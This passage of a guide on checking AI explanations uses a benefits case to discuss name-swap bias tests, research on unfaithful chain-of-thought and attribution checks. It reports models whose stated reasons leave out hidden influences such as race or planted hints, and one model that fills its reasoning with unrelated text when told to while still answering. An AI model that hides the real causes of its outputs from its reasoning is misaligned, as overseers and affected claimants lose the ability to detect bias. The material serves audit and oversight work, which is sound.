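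With a bare prompt, the open models' interview rates differed by less than about 2 percentage points between groups. When Karvonen and Marks added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and culture, the differences rose to as much as 12 points and consistently favoured Black over white applicants and women over men.

Keyword searches and a review by a second language model found no mention of race or sex in the written justifications. Karvonen and Marks examined Claude 4 Sonnet most closely, in a scenario where it recommended interviews for Black and female applicants 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision on 63 CVs changed when the name changed, and the reasoning for those CVs contained no mention of race or sex either.

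Removing names would not solve the problem. In another test, the CVs were anonymous but listed membership of a college alumni network. Open models favoured applicants linked to historically Black colleges over those linked to mostly white colleges of similar standing.

Asking for reasons can also change the decision. When the commercial models had to write out their reasoning first, the racial gap disappeared, but it returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites other studies in which asking for an explanation made predictions less accurate. A test of the agency's assistant therefore has to use the exact instructions caseworkers will use.

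### Loans and university places

Karvonen and Marks chose in advance to test race and sex. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had a language model read 30 applications and suggest other factors that might affect decisions. For each factor, the software then produced two versions of many applications, one with the factor and one without. The researchers reported a factor if it shifted decisions significantly and the tested model's reasoning cited it in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where the decision flipped. They tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions.

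Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In its reasoning, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in the rejected application, but as outweighed by good credit in the approved one, although the ratio was the same. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When changing the sentence about religion changed the decision, it cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of cases.

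All the unmentioned effects of sex favoured women, and all those of race or ethnicity favoured minorities. The direction may differ at a benefits agency, since none of these tests used benefit claims. Two Gemma models also approved loan applications written in a formal tone 3 to 4 points more often, and three models favoured applicants who seemed proficient in English. A claimant who writes informally or in a second language could be at a similar disadvantage, and her caseworker would not learn of it from the assistant's reasons.

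These effects are small, mostly between 2 and 6 points, and the loan and university applications were synthetic. About a third of the reported effects have a 95 per cent confidence interval that includes zero, so some may not be real. The method also missed 15 per cent of the biases that Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a model to show.

A model that does mention ethnicity is not necessarily more trustworthy. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned applicants' likely background, and in loan cases described it as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Such a disclaimer does not show that the background had no effect.

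### Changing only Ms M's name

The agency can run the same kind of experiment on its assistant. It sends Ms M's complete file to the model 100 times, then 100 times more with her name replaced by one that suggests a different ethnic background. It has to change the name everywhere, including in letters and her email address. Repeated runs will differ because the assistant's temperature is set to 0.7. If it were set to zero, 100 runs might reveal little more than a single run.

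Suppose these are the results:

| | Her own name | The other name |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 | 100 |
| Recommended referral | 64 | 46 |
| Reasons call the six-day delay serious | 66 | 47 |
| Reasons mention her name or background | 0 | 0 |

The difference in referral rates is 18 points. Its 95 per cent confidence interval is

0.18 ± 1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36 / 100 + 0.46 × 0.54 / 100) = 0.18 ± 0.14

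or roughly 4 to 32 points. The name probably matters, although the size of the effect is very uncertain. The third row resembles the loan case, because the model describes the same delay as serious more often under one name than under the other. Someone who read a single explanation would find nothing wrong with it.

No reason in 200 runs mentioned her name. The true rate of such mentions could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent, but the agency can be fairly sure that reading the reasons would almost never reveal the problem. The test shows that the name raises the chance of referral, but the agency can't tell which of the 64 referrals resulted from it.

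If the counts had been 55 and 50, the interval would have run from about −9 to 19 points. The agency still could not have ruled out an effect of the name, since effects of 3 to 5 points were typical in the hiring tests by Arcuschin and colleagues. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 4-point difference, the agency would need about 2,450 runs with each name.

A single replacement name also provides only weak evidence about ethnicity. The two names may suggest different ages or social classes, or the model may associate one with a well-known person. The agency should therefore try several names from each background. If a third name from Ms M's background also produced 46 referrals, her particular name would be a likelier cause than her ethnicity. A test that changes only the name will miss any effect of her birthplace or her written English.

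To find out whether other claimants are affected, the agency can run many files once under each name and count the pairs in which the recommendation flips. Suppose it does this for 200 claimants from Ms M's background. The assistant recommends referral only under the real name for 24 of them, and only under the substitute name for 8. Random variation should cause about as many flips in each direction, so the imbalance is what matters. McNemar's test, which Arcuschin and colleagues also used, measures it as

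(24 − 8)² / (24 + 8) = 8

Chance alone would produce a value this high about once in 200 tests. The net effect is 16 extra referrals among 200 people, or 8 percentage points, with a confidence interval of about 3 to 13 points.

### Planted hints, from 2023 to 2026

The first measurements of the gap between a model's stated reasons and the causes of its answers used exam questions. In a 2023 study, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues planted misleading cues in the prompts. In some prompts, an expert supposedly favoured a particular answer. In others, the positions of the correct answers to the example questions followed a pattern. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), the cues systematically influenced the models' answers, but the written reasoning never mentioned them.

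Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* applied a similar test to models trained to reason at length. It added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions and counted how often the reasoning acknowledged a hint that had influenced the answer. The rate was 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so length does not show that an explanation is complete. After models learned in training to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning acknowledged the hints less than 2 per cent of the time.

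Young repeated the test in early 2026 on 12 open models with 498 questions. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it in 39.7 per cent of cases for the worst model and 89.9 per cent for the best. By a keyword count, the hint appeared in the reasoning in roughly 88 per cent of cases and in the final answer in roughly 29 per cent. An agency that shows caseworkers only the final answer should at least log the reasoning as well.

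Higher scores in later studies do not by themselves show that models have improved since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test and 39 per cent in Anthropic's, but the prompts, model version and method of judging the reasoning differed somewhat. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) had three automated judges assess the same 10,276 cases, and they rated 69.7, 74.4 and 82.6 per cent of them faithful. One judge's ratings placed a model first of 12, while another's placed it seventh.

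The judges disagreed mainly over what counts as acknowledging a hint. If the reasoning mentions that a professor prefers answer B but gives other grounds for choosing B, a lenient judge accepts the mention, while a strict one accepts it only if the reasoning treats the professor's view as a reason. The agency faces the same choice when it checks the reasons in a name-swap test. It should decide beforehand what counts as an acknowledgement and have people read a sample.

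### Have the newest models improved?

The developers' own reports from autumn 2026 are mixed. According to Davies and Bearman's review, Anthropic's recent models still produce some unfaithful reasoning, but less as they become more capable. Google DeepMind describes the reasoning of Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than that of its earlier models but still legible and informative. OpenAI reports a clear decline.

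OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a second model reads Astra's reasoning and tries to work out what influenced Astra's answer or what Astra did. This was harder than with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra's reasoning is shorter and less informative, and sometimes almost absent. In one set of health questions, a change to the prompt shifted the answers, but even long reasoning gave an "independent-looking rationale". Astra's final answers to the same questions cited the change more often than the older model's did, which is an improvement for anyone who reads only the answers. This is the opposite of the pattern in Young's keyword count.

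Astra is also much better at following instructions about what its reasoning should look like. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, it complied 60.9 per cent of the time, against 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Told not to reason about a history question, it filled its reasoning with descriptions of sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, and still answered correctly. This should worry an agency that tells its assistant never to mention ethnicity, because the instruction could remove the word from the reasoning while ethnicity still influences the recommendation.

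Davies and Bearman found that none of the three developers reports a full set of faithfulness tests, and that their results are hard to compare because their methods differ. Davies and Bearman want qualified outsiders to have access to the raw reasoning, but developers have reasons to withhold it, since competitors could train models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information. An agency that rents a model should therefore find out whether it receives the reasoning itself or a summary, because summarizing can leave out more information.

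### When written reasoning carries information

The experiments with names and hints look for failures. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked instead whether explanations help people predict what a model will do next. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, short descriptions of patients, employees and others. A model might have to predict whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. Other models then predicted what it would answer for a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure is the share of avoidable errors that the explanation removes:

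(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Every model's explanations helped on average, removing between 11 and 37 per cent of the errors, depending on the model. A rise in accuracy from 80 to 86 per cent, for example, would mean that 30 per cent of the errors had been removed. The explanations helped most on diabetes cases and least on moral dilemmas.

Another model's explanation provided much of the same benefit. When Mayne and colleagues substituted an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer, it removed 28 to 33 per cent of the errors. The model's own explanation did only 2 to 4 percentage points better. This suggests that a model's explanation contains some information about its own workings, but most of the benefit seems to come from having any sensible explanation of the case.

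Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the next case wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. An overseer relying on the stated principle would have expected it to let the car continue towards the women.

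The case for trusting written reasoning is stronger when the model cannot do the task without it. Karvonen and Marks suggest that screening CVs is a poor test of reasoning in general, because a model can easily decide first and then produce a plausible justification. On a hard calculation, the answer may depend on the written steps. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires inside ordinary text, and generally learned more in its tests when the reasoning was longer.

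Ms M's file could contain both kinds of task. To work out how much she was overpaid over 14 months of changing income, the assistant would probably need to write down the intermediate sums. A caseworker can check those sums, and they are useful even if the model did something else internally. The assistant would not need to write down any steps to remark that her account "seems inconsistent". The agency can test whether the model uses its written steps by changing one monthly figure in them and letting the model continue. If the total changes accordingly, the model is using them.

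### Reading internal activity

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the bias from inside the open models. They ran many short texts about people through each model and averaged the activations separately for Black and white people, and for men and women. The difference between two such averages gives a direction, which works like a scale on which the model's numbers for any text have a position. They then moved every text to the midpoint of that scale:

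v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u

Here v is the list of activations, u is the direction, ⟨v, u⟩ is the text's position along it, and b is the midpoint. If texts about one group average 3 and texts about the other average 1, the midpoint is 2. Every CV, including one at 2.7, moves to 2, so the model can no longer use this direction to distinguish them.

The edit usually reduced the gaps in interview rates to less than 1 point and always to less than 2.5 points. On a general knowledge test, two of the models lost less than half a point, but the two Gemma-3 models lost 1.1 and 3.7 points. An agency would have to check whether its own model still read files accurately after such an edit.

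The edit also worked on the anonymous CVs that listed a college, although Karvonen and Marks had calculated the direction from entirely different texts. This is good evidence that the models were inferring race from the college and using it, which no one could have learned from the written reasoning.

Internal inspection still cannot produce a list of the reasons for referring Ms M. Researchers have to choose a concept, such as race or sex, before they can look for it, and Karvonen and Marks reduced each to two categories. The method also requires access to the activations, which an agency usually lacks if it rents its model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond reading a model's reasoning. For now, the most practical such method for an agency is to change the file and rerun the model, because this works with any model.

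### What an overseer can use a self-explanation for

A self-explanation is most useful as a list of claims to check. If the assistant recommends referring Ms M because "there is no report of the new address", a caseworker can search the full file and find the note of her phone call. The note shows that the statement is false, whether or not it was the real reason for the recommendation.

The overseer can also test the explanation by drawing a prediction from it. If the assistant attributes the referral to the missing report, the agency can add the phone note to the file, rerun the case 100 times and see whether the referral rate falls. Ren and colleagues rank reruns above an agent's own account because they provide evidence about the model that the explanation alone could not.

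Overseers should give more weight to a factor's presence in an explanation than to its absence. If Ms M's ethnicity appears in the reasoning, even described as irrelevant, the agency should investigate at once. If it does not appear, the overseer has learned almost nothing about whether it affected the recommendation. An auditor should therefore never accept explanations that omit protected characteristics as proof that a system does not discriminate, however convincing caseworkers find them.

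The agency also should not copy the assistant's explanation into Ms M's notice as the reasons for her referral. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment and Colorado's August draft both require accuracy, and the assistant's explanation of itself may be inaccurate. If the assistant chose whom to refer, the agency could give Ms M the assistant's instructions, the documents it received and the results of tests on her file, but might still be unable to tell her why the assistant picked her.

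## Testing whether an explanation is true of the model

The agency can test the assistant's stated reasons by changing Ms M's file and rerunning the model. Attributions also need testing, because software can produce a neat list of contributions that barely reflects how the model works.

An explanation is convincing if readers believe it, stable if it stays the same when someone reruns the method or changes something irrelevant, and faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output. None of these properties guarantees the others. Suppose the agency's software reported, every time, that Ms M scored 0.75 because she had missed two appointments. Her caseworker might well believe this explanation, and it would be stable, but it would be unfaithful because the formula has no input for appointments.

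### Explaining a scrambled model

A *saliency map* highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to an image-recognition network. Researchers used to judge many of these maps by eye. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested them by replacing a network's trained numbers with random ones. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can memorise without learning anything general. A map that looks the same after either change cannot be describing what the network learned.

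Two methods, guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced nearly the same maps no matter how much of the network was randomized. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test because their maps changed. Integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird, even though the signs of the contributions no longer matched the original. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced images similar to some of the maps.

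A failure may depend partly on how the test is built. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) reports that later researchers argued that the results depend on the data and redesigned the test, which guided backpropagation then passed. But the problem also occurs outside image recognition. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one classifier learned from real breast cancer data and another from random labels, yet their SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart.

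The agency can scramble its own formula by swapping the numbers for reporting late and living alone, so that reporting late adds 0.05 and living alone adds 0.20. Ms M would still score 0.75, but the contribution of the late report should fall from 0.35 to 0.20 and that of living alone should rise from 0.05 to 0.20, while that of the move should stay at 0.25. If the software still ranks the late report first, the agency should reject the software.

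The agency can also show caseworkers explanations of both formulas without telling them which formula is real. If they find the explanations of the scrambled formula just as convincing, their confidence is no evidence that the explanations of the real formula are faithful.

### Trying the software on a formula you know

Nobody knows the right attribution for most models, so Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small neural networks by hand, for which it is known, and tested common methods on them in *XAI-Units*. Every method was almost exactly right on a plain weighted sum. The methods' errors varied much more when one input could cancel another's effect. In that case, the average squared error was 0.055 for a method that samples Shapley values and 0.470 for KernelSHAP. Both estimate Shapley values, so the gap probably comes from poor estimation rather than a different idea of importance.

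Lee and colleagues also found that Captum, a popular software library, applied one step of an attribution method called DeepLIFT in the wrong place. This produced an error of 62.9 on one of their test models, which fell to zero once they corrected the mistake. An agency could check its own software for this kind of mistake in an afternoon by running it on Ms M's formula, where the correct value for living alone is 0.05.

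An explanation method that does well on one model may not do well on another. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark for tabular data, found that no method was always best and warns against choosing one by reputation. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, tested three methods on 32 datasets and found that the quality of the explanations seemed to depend mainly on how complex the data were and how the inputs were distributed. The agency therefore has to test its method on its own claimants' data.

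These benchmarks also depend on what their builders count as the right answer. Lee and colleagues derived their right answers by setting inputs to a reference value, usually zero. Doing this to Ms M's inputs one at a time would give the late report a contribution of 0.50, so a correctly calculated Shapley value of 0.35 would count as an error.

### Why removing the late report takes away 0.50

A *deletion test* removes an input that is important according to the explanation and measures how far the score falls. In Ms M's case, the late report has an attribution of 0.35. With the report on time, her score falls by 0.50, from 0.75 to 0.25.

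Both numbers are right. The deletion starts from her complete file, where the change of address is present, so it removes the report's own 0.20 and the whole extra 0.30. The attribution averages this with the opposite case, in which the late report arrives before the move and adds only 0.20:

(0.20 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.35

A reader who sees only the attribution may subtract 0.35 from 0.75 and conclude that she would have scored 0.40 by reporting on time. At the agency's threshold of 0.60 this mistake does no harm, because 0.40 and the correct score, 0.25, are both below it. If the threshold were 0.30, the reader would wrongly conclude that she would have been investigated even if she had reported on time. An auditor could make a different mistake and reject the attribution as false, even though removing the late report and the move together lowers the score by 0.60, the sum of their contributions.

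Testing the order of the contributions is fairer. The agency removes the inputs one at a time, starting with the one that contributes most, and checks whether the score falls faster than when it removes them in random order.

| Order of removal | Start | After one | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late report, move, living alone | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Average of all six orders | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
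| Living alone, move, late report | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Ms M's attribution passes because its order is in the first row. Contributions of 0.60, 0.04 and 0.01 would also have passed, because the test doesn't measure size. To check the sizes, the agency has to compare the software's estimates with exact values on a formula small enough to calculate in full. A counterfactual is much easier to test, because the agency only has to check whether the model returns 0.25 for a punctual report.

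### Claimants who could not exist

Ms M's three inputs are easy to remove separately. But suppose a larger model also used the number of days at the current address, and she had lived at hers for 14 days. Removing only the change of address would describe a claimant who has not moved but has lived at her address for just two weeks. The training data contained nobody like that, so training did not determine how the model should score her. If the score falls, the agency cannot tell whether the move mattered or the impossible combination of inputs caused the drop. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites the same difficulty in tests on images. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, points out that LIME can produce people with two occupations, or none, if each occupation has its own column.

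The replacement value can also change which method performs best. *Back to the Baseline* describes an earlier study in which the ranking of six methods varied with the value that replaced the deleted parts. In *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025), SHAP did worse on average than a random baseline in an insertion test, which adds inputs back instead of removing them. The test filled in the missing inputs with random draws from a bell curve. These may not match any real person, so the test itself could partly explain SHAP's poor result.

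The agency should change linked inputs together, take replacement values from real claimants, and repeat the test with a second replacement rule. If the method beats a random order under only one rule, the agency has not shown that the method works. Another option, Remove and Retrain, trains a new model without the inputs that the explanation ranked highest and measures how much accuracy it loses. This avoids testing the model on people who could not exist, but it tests a different model from the one that scored Ms M.

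### When a rerun gives different reasons

An exact calculation for Ms M always gives the late report 0.35, but software that samples the orders of arrival may give a different value. In any one order the late report gets either 0.20 or 0.50. With only ten random orders, the move would get a higher value than the late report in about 17 per cent of runs, compared with less than one in 1,000 runs with 100 orders.

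The problem is harder to remove from large models. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, explained the same predictions five times, each time with a new sample of 100 reference cases. For a neural network trained on data about 45,000 borrowers, the leading input differed between runs in 42.9 per cent of comparisons. On two much smaller datasets, the leading input stayed the same in about 96 per cent of runs. Even there, the top three reasons for one applicant whom the model confidently refused were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in the first run, but savings, checking account and credit history in the second.

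The overall distance between the two sets of numbers can miss small changes that reorder nearly equal inputs, so practically none of the comparisons looked worrying by that measure. An agency should therefore count how often there is a change in the reasons it would print.

Making explanations more stable can also distort them. Hwang and colleagues condensed the reference cases into a few typical ones, which made the reruns far more alike. On the borrower data, however, the resulting top three differed from those calculated with the full reference population by more than the paper's threshold in 78 to 90 per cent of comparisons. Saving the random seed also makes an explanation repeatable, but it doesn't show whether another seed would have given different reasons.

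Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the results of several runs, which is practical for most agencies. Their run on the borrower data took about 24 hours for 9,000 people on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per person. At that speed, five runs for each of the agency's 200 monthly referrals would take less than three hours.

A stability test should also include harmless changes, such as recording lateness in weeks instead of days. Patel recommends first measuring a *noise floor*, which is how much an explanation varies when nothing changes. In an experiment on 120 people from United States census data, Patel grouped ages into bands without retraining the model. The contribution SHAP assigned to age moved by more than its noise floor under all six groupings. LIME's did so under only two, largely because LIME varied more between reruns. Without the noise floor, an auditor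 might have attributed ordinary noise to the age bands.

Grouping the ages greatly changed the contribution SHAP assigned to age for between 45 and 94 per cent of people, without changing their predicted class. The ranking of the inputs hardly changed, so a notice listing only the main reasons would have stayed much the same. Patel also shows that when ages are grouped, SHAP is in effect explaining a slightly different person, so the change in contribution was not necessarily an error.

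### When two methods disagree

Different explanation methods can also contradict each other about the same score. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 of them had often run into this. They cared less about the exact numbers than about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the score.

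Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top inputs that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = number of shared inputs in the top k / k

If the reference case has none of Ms M's features, her two largest contributions are the late report and the move. If the reference case includes a move, they are the late report and living alone. The two lists share one of two inputs, so their agreement is 0.5. The other measures compare the order of the inputs, their direction, or both.

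The study applied LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods to risk scores for 4,937 criminal defendants and to predictions about 1,000 German loan applications, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the defendants' data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings of the inputs for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger for the loan applications, which had 20 inputs compared with the defendants' seven, and stronger still for the news articles. For the photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely, while two of the gradient methods had almost no correlation with each other.

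In a second study, 25 participants saw pairs of explanations and said which they would rely on when the two conflicted. They chose KernelSHAP 67 per cent of the time and one of the gradient methods only 7 per cent of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned which explanation matched their intuition. Of the fourteen who had met such conflicts at work, seven followed a personal rule, such as picking a favourite method, five had no way to decide, and only two suggested something like measuring faithfulness.

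Intuition is a poor way to judge whether an explanation is true of the model. A caseworker who already thinks that people who move are hiding something will prefer an explanation that attributes the recommendation to the move, whether or not the move affected the model's output.

The two methods may also disagree without either being wrong. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that asking which method is correct usually makes little sense, because each defines importance through its own reference case and other assumptions. The agency should first give both methods the same reference case. If they still disagree, and the difference in what they measure doesn't explain it, the likely causes are too few samples or faulty software.

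*XALIGN* (2026) treats agreement among methods as a practical sign that an explanation is robust, and disagreement as a reason to investigate. Investigating disagreement is sound advice, but agreement is weaker evidence, because two methods that use the same badly chosen reference case can both leave out Ms M's move. Developers can also train a model to make the methods agree, as in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023).

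### When the explainer has something to lose

All these tests assume that the agency wants to know the answer. Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. In a cooperative setting, such as an engineer debugging a model, the person producing the explanation wants it to be as informative as possible. In an adversarial one, such as a bank refusing someone a loan, the bank knows the applicant may use the explanation against it in court, so it has a reason to prefer one that is hard to contest. The bank also chooses the explanation method and its settings, the reference data and the model.

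In the German loan data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94 per cent of predictions, but their explanations could differ even when they made the same prediction for a patient. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complex model has no unique true reason for a decision, so an examiner has no standard by which to call the bank's choice of explanation wrong. A deployer can also deliberately make a biased model look harmless.

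They conclude that an examiner who can submit cases to the model should ignore the deployer's explanations and test the decisions directly. This is good advice for an auditor who suspects discrimination, but it helps Ms M less, because she cannot query the model and needs an account of her own case. The agency's freedom also has limits, because anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual.

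One remedy is to make the deployer choose its explanation method before it knows whose case it will have to explain. In *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), the deployer publishes a cryptographic commitment to one model and to the settings of its explanation method, a version of LIME. With each explanation it sends a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the recipient verify the calculation without seeing the model's weights. In tests with neural networks and standard LIME, a proof took at most 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check. The proof rules out a secret change of model or method, but the deployer could still have committed to poor settings. Ms M's agency could more simply include its settings and reference case in the checkpoints it sends to the audit office.

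An auditor with access to the model can judge whether the settings are sensible, but claimants' letters alone are not enough. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) finds that, when there are many inputs, it is practically impossible for an auditor to check explanations using only individual decisions and the explanations that came with them. Each explanation applies to people very similar to the recipient, and there may be hardly any such people. Twenty yes-or-no inputs allow more than a million combinations, so 10,000 claimants can cover less than 1 per cent of them. The auditor therefore needs to submit invented cases, and ideally to see the code and training data as well.

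The agency can also publish its settings. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for research papers that use attributions, arguing that every method relies on assumptions. An agency's version would include the reference case, the rule for filling in missing inputs, the number of samples and the software version. Ms M's lawyer could then ask how the attribution would change with a different reference case. The agency would have to defend its choice, though publication doesn't settle which reference case is best.

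### A checklist before the first notice

The agency should decide what counts as a failure before it runs these tests, and repeat them whenever it retrains the model or updates the software.

| Test | What a failure looks like | What to do then |
|---|---|---|
| Run the software on a known formula | Living alone gets 0.12 instead of 0.05 | Increase the number of samples; if the error remains, repair or replace the software |
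| Scramble the model | The late report still gets 0.35 | Reject the method |
| Remove inputs in order of importance | The score falls no faster than in a random order | Check for impossible claimants and try another replacement rule; if it fails again, reject the method |
| Rerun with new samples | The main reasons change from run to run | Take more samples; if two inputs remain nearly equal, present them as equal |
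| Make a harmless change | The contributions move well beyond the noise floor | Find out whether the model's input really changed, and log how the agency records that input |
| Change the reference case or method | The move disappears from the list | Name the comparison in the notice, and give both results to the overseer |
| Ask readers what the explanation implies | They expect a score of 0.40 for a punctual report | Add the correct figure, 0.25 |
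| Have an outsider repeat the calculation | The published settings give a different result | Stop using the method until someone has found the cause, and correct any notices already sent |

If no method passes, the agency should leave attributions out of its notices. It can still give Ms M the facts from the log and any counterfactuals it has checked by running the model.

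## Deciding when to use a simpler model instead

An explanation of Ms M's score can pass every test on that checklist without showing an overseer how the model treats anyone else. If overseers need to know that, the agency may do better with an *interpretable model*, which is simple enough that people can read its calculation as the explanation.

### Two rules that explain Ms M in the same way

Suppose a vendor offers the agency a replacement for its formula that is identical, except that it gives 0.90 to any claimant who has neither reported late nor moved. Mr K has done neither, and he lives with others.

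| Claimant | Agency's rule | Vendor's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ms M | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Ms M with a punctual report | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ms M without the move | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Ms M living with others | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Mr K | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Ms M would get the same score and the same one-change answers from either rule. She would also get the same anchor, because both rules refer everyone who reported late and moved, and the same attribution if the reference case had moved. But the agency's rule does not refer Mr K, who neither reported late nor moved, while the vendor's rule refers him and everyone else who did neither, 7,200 people in Ms M's month. The agency would immediately notice so many referrals, but Ms M could not, and nor could a reviewer who saw only her file.

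An attribution that compared Ms M with someone like Mr K would expose the difference, because it would show a fall from 0.90 to 0.75 under the vendor's rule and a rise from 0.10 to 0.75 under the other formula. It would also help if the agency guaranteed that none of the three features ever lowers a score. Ms M would have scored 0.25 with a punctual report, so Mr K, who has none of the features, could score at most 0.25. She could then rule out the vendor's rule without seeing either formula.

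### When an explanation is informative

Günther and colleagues turn this idea into a definition. It starts with ℱ, the set of all models that the reader considers possible. Ms M's score rules out some of them, and the explanation may rule out more:

P = {g ∈ ℱ : g(x) = f(x)}

Q = {g ∈ P : E(g, x) = E(f, x)}

Here x is Ms M, f is the real model and E(f, x) is the explanation. P contains the models that give her the right score. Q contains those that would also give her the same explanation or, if a method allows several answers, those for which her explanation would be valid. The explanation is *informative* if

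Pr(Q|S ≠ P|S) > 0

where S is a large enough random group of other people, and P|S and Q|S are the combinations of scores that the models in each set could give that group. In other words, there must be some chance that the explanation rules out a way of scoring other people that was still possible when Ms M knew only her own score. "You scored 0.75 because the formula gives 0.75" is perfectly faithful but fails this test.

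For the usual methods, the answer depends on what the reader already knows about the model:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any smooth function, even one with a limit on its steepness | The steepness is limited and can change only gradually |
| SHAP, with correlations broken | A decision tree of any depth, or a sum of such trees with one for each input | The model is a tree with a known limit on its depth |
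| Anchor | A tree of any depth, if the anchor's precision is below 100 per cent | The tree's depth has a known limit, or the precision is exactly 100 per cent |
| Counterfactual | A tree of any depth or any continuous function, if a closer counterfactual might exist | The tree's depth has a known limit, the score can change only so fast and the counterfactual's score is given, or no closer counterfactual exists |

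The proofs for the second column construct a rival model. For any finite group of people and any scores assigned to them, a sufficiently deep tree can put each person in a separate endpoint, give them exactly those scores, and still produce Ms M's explanation. A tree with at most K questions on any path has at most 2ᴷ endpoints, so it cannot match arbitrary scores for more than 2ᴷ people.

Steepness limits instead cap how much the score can change for a given change in an input. If the cap is 0.01 per 100 euros of income, and a claimant with 2,000 euros scores 0.40, then an otherwise identical claimant with 2,100 euros must score between 0.39 and 0.41.

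Günther and colleagues prove that any finite number of explanations is uninformative about the models in the second column, with a small exception for overlapping anchors. The results hold even if the agency is honest and calculates everything exactly. However, they concern what a reader can rule out with certainty, and an overseer with 200 explanations might still learn what is probable. In the third column, explanations count as informative if they rule out a single combination of scores, which is a weaker standard than it seems. A tree with 20 questions on each path can have over a million endpoints, so knowing that limit would hardly help anyone.

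The theorems assume inputs that vary continuously, such as income, so almost nobody matches Ms M's counterfactual exactly. With three yes-or-no inputs, many people do match it, and her one-change answers correctly describe how the model scores those people, although she still learns nothing about Mr K from them.

### Reading an attribution can be no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether people can use an attribution to answer a specific question, such as whether raising an input would raise the score, or whether the input matters at all near the person's current value. Their theorem covers SHAP, integrated gradients and any other method whose contributions add up to the whole gap and, for a model that simply adds up separate effects, depend only on each input's own effect. For any way of turning such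 an attribution into a yes or a no,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of answering yes when yes is correct, and specificity is the guaranteed chance of answering no when no is correct. Tossing a coin scores 0.5 on each, for a total of 1, and nobody can guarantee that reading the attribution will do better.

A feature can get a contribution of zero even when changing it would change the person's score, because contributions also depend on how the model treats the reference cases, which may be very different from the person. For example, if Ms M's reference case has also moved, her own move gets a contribution of zero, even though her score would fall to 0.35 without it. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival, which such values cannot show.

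The theorem applies only to fairly flexible classes of models, but attributions can be misleading for simple models too. For formulas of the form axⁿ − x, with a random a and a certain kind of reference population, the attribution has the wrong sign between 25 and 50 per cent of the time. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related failure for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs. It recommends attributing the score to groups of inputs instead, as the agency did in its notice to Ms M.

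### How far this applies to trained models

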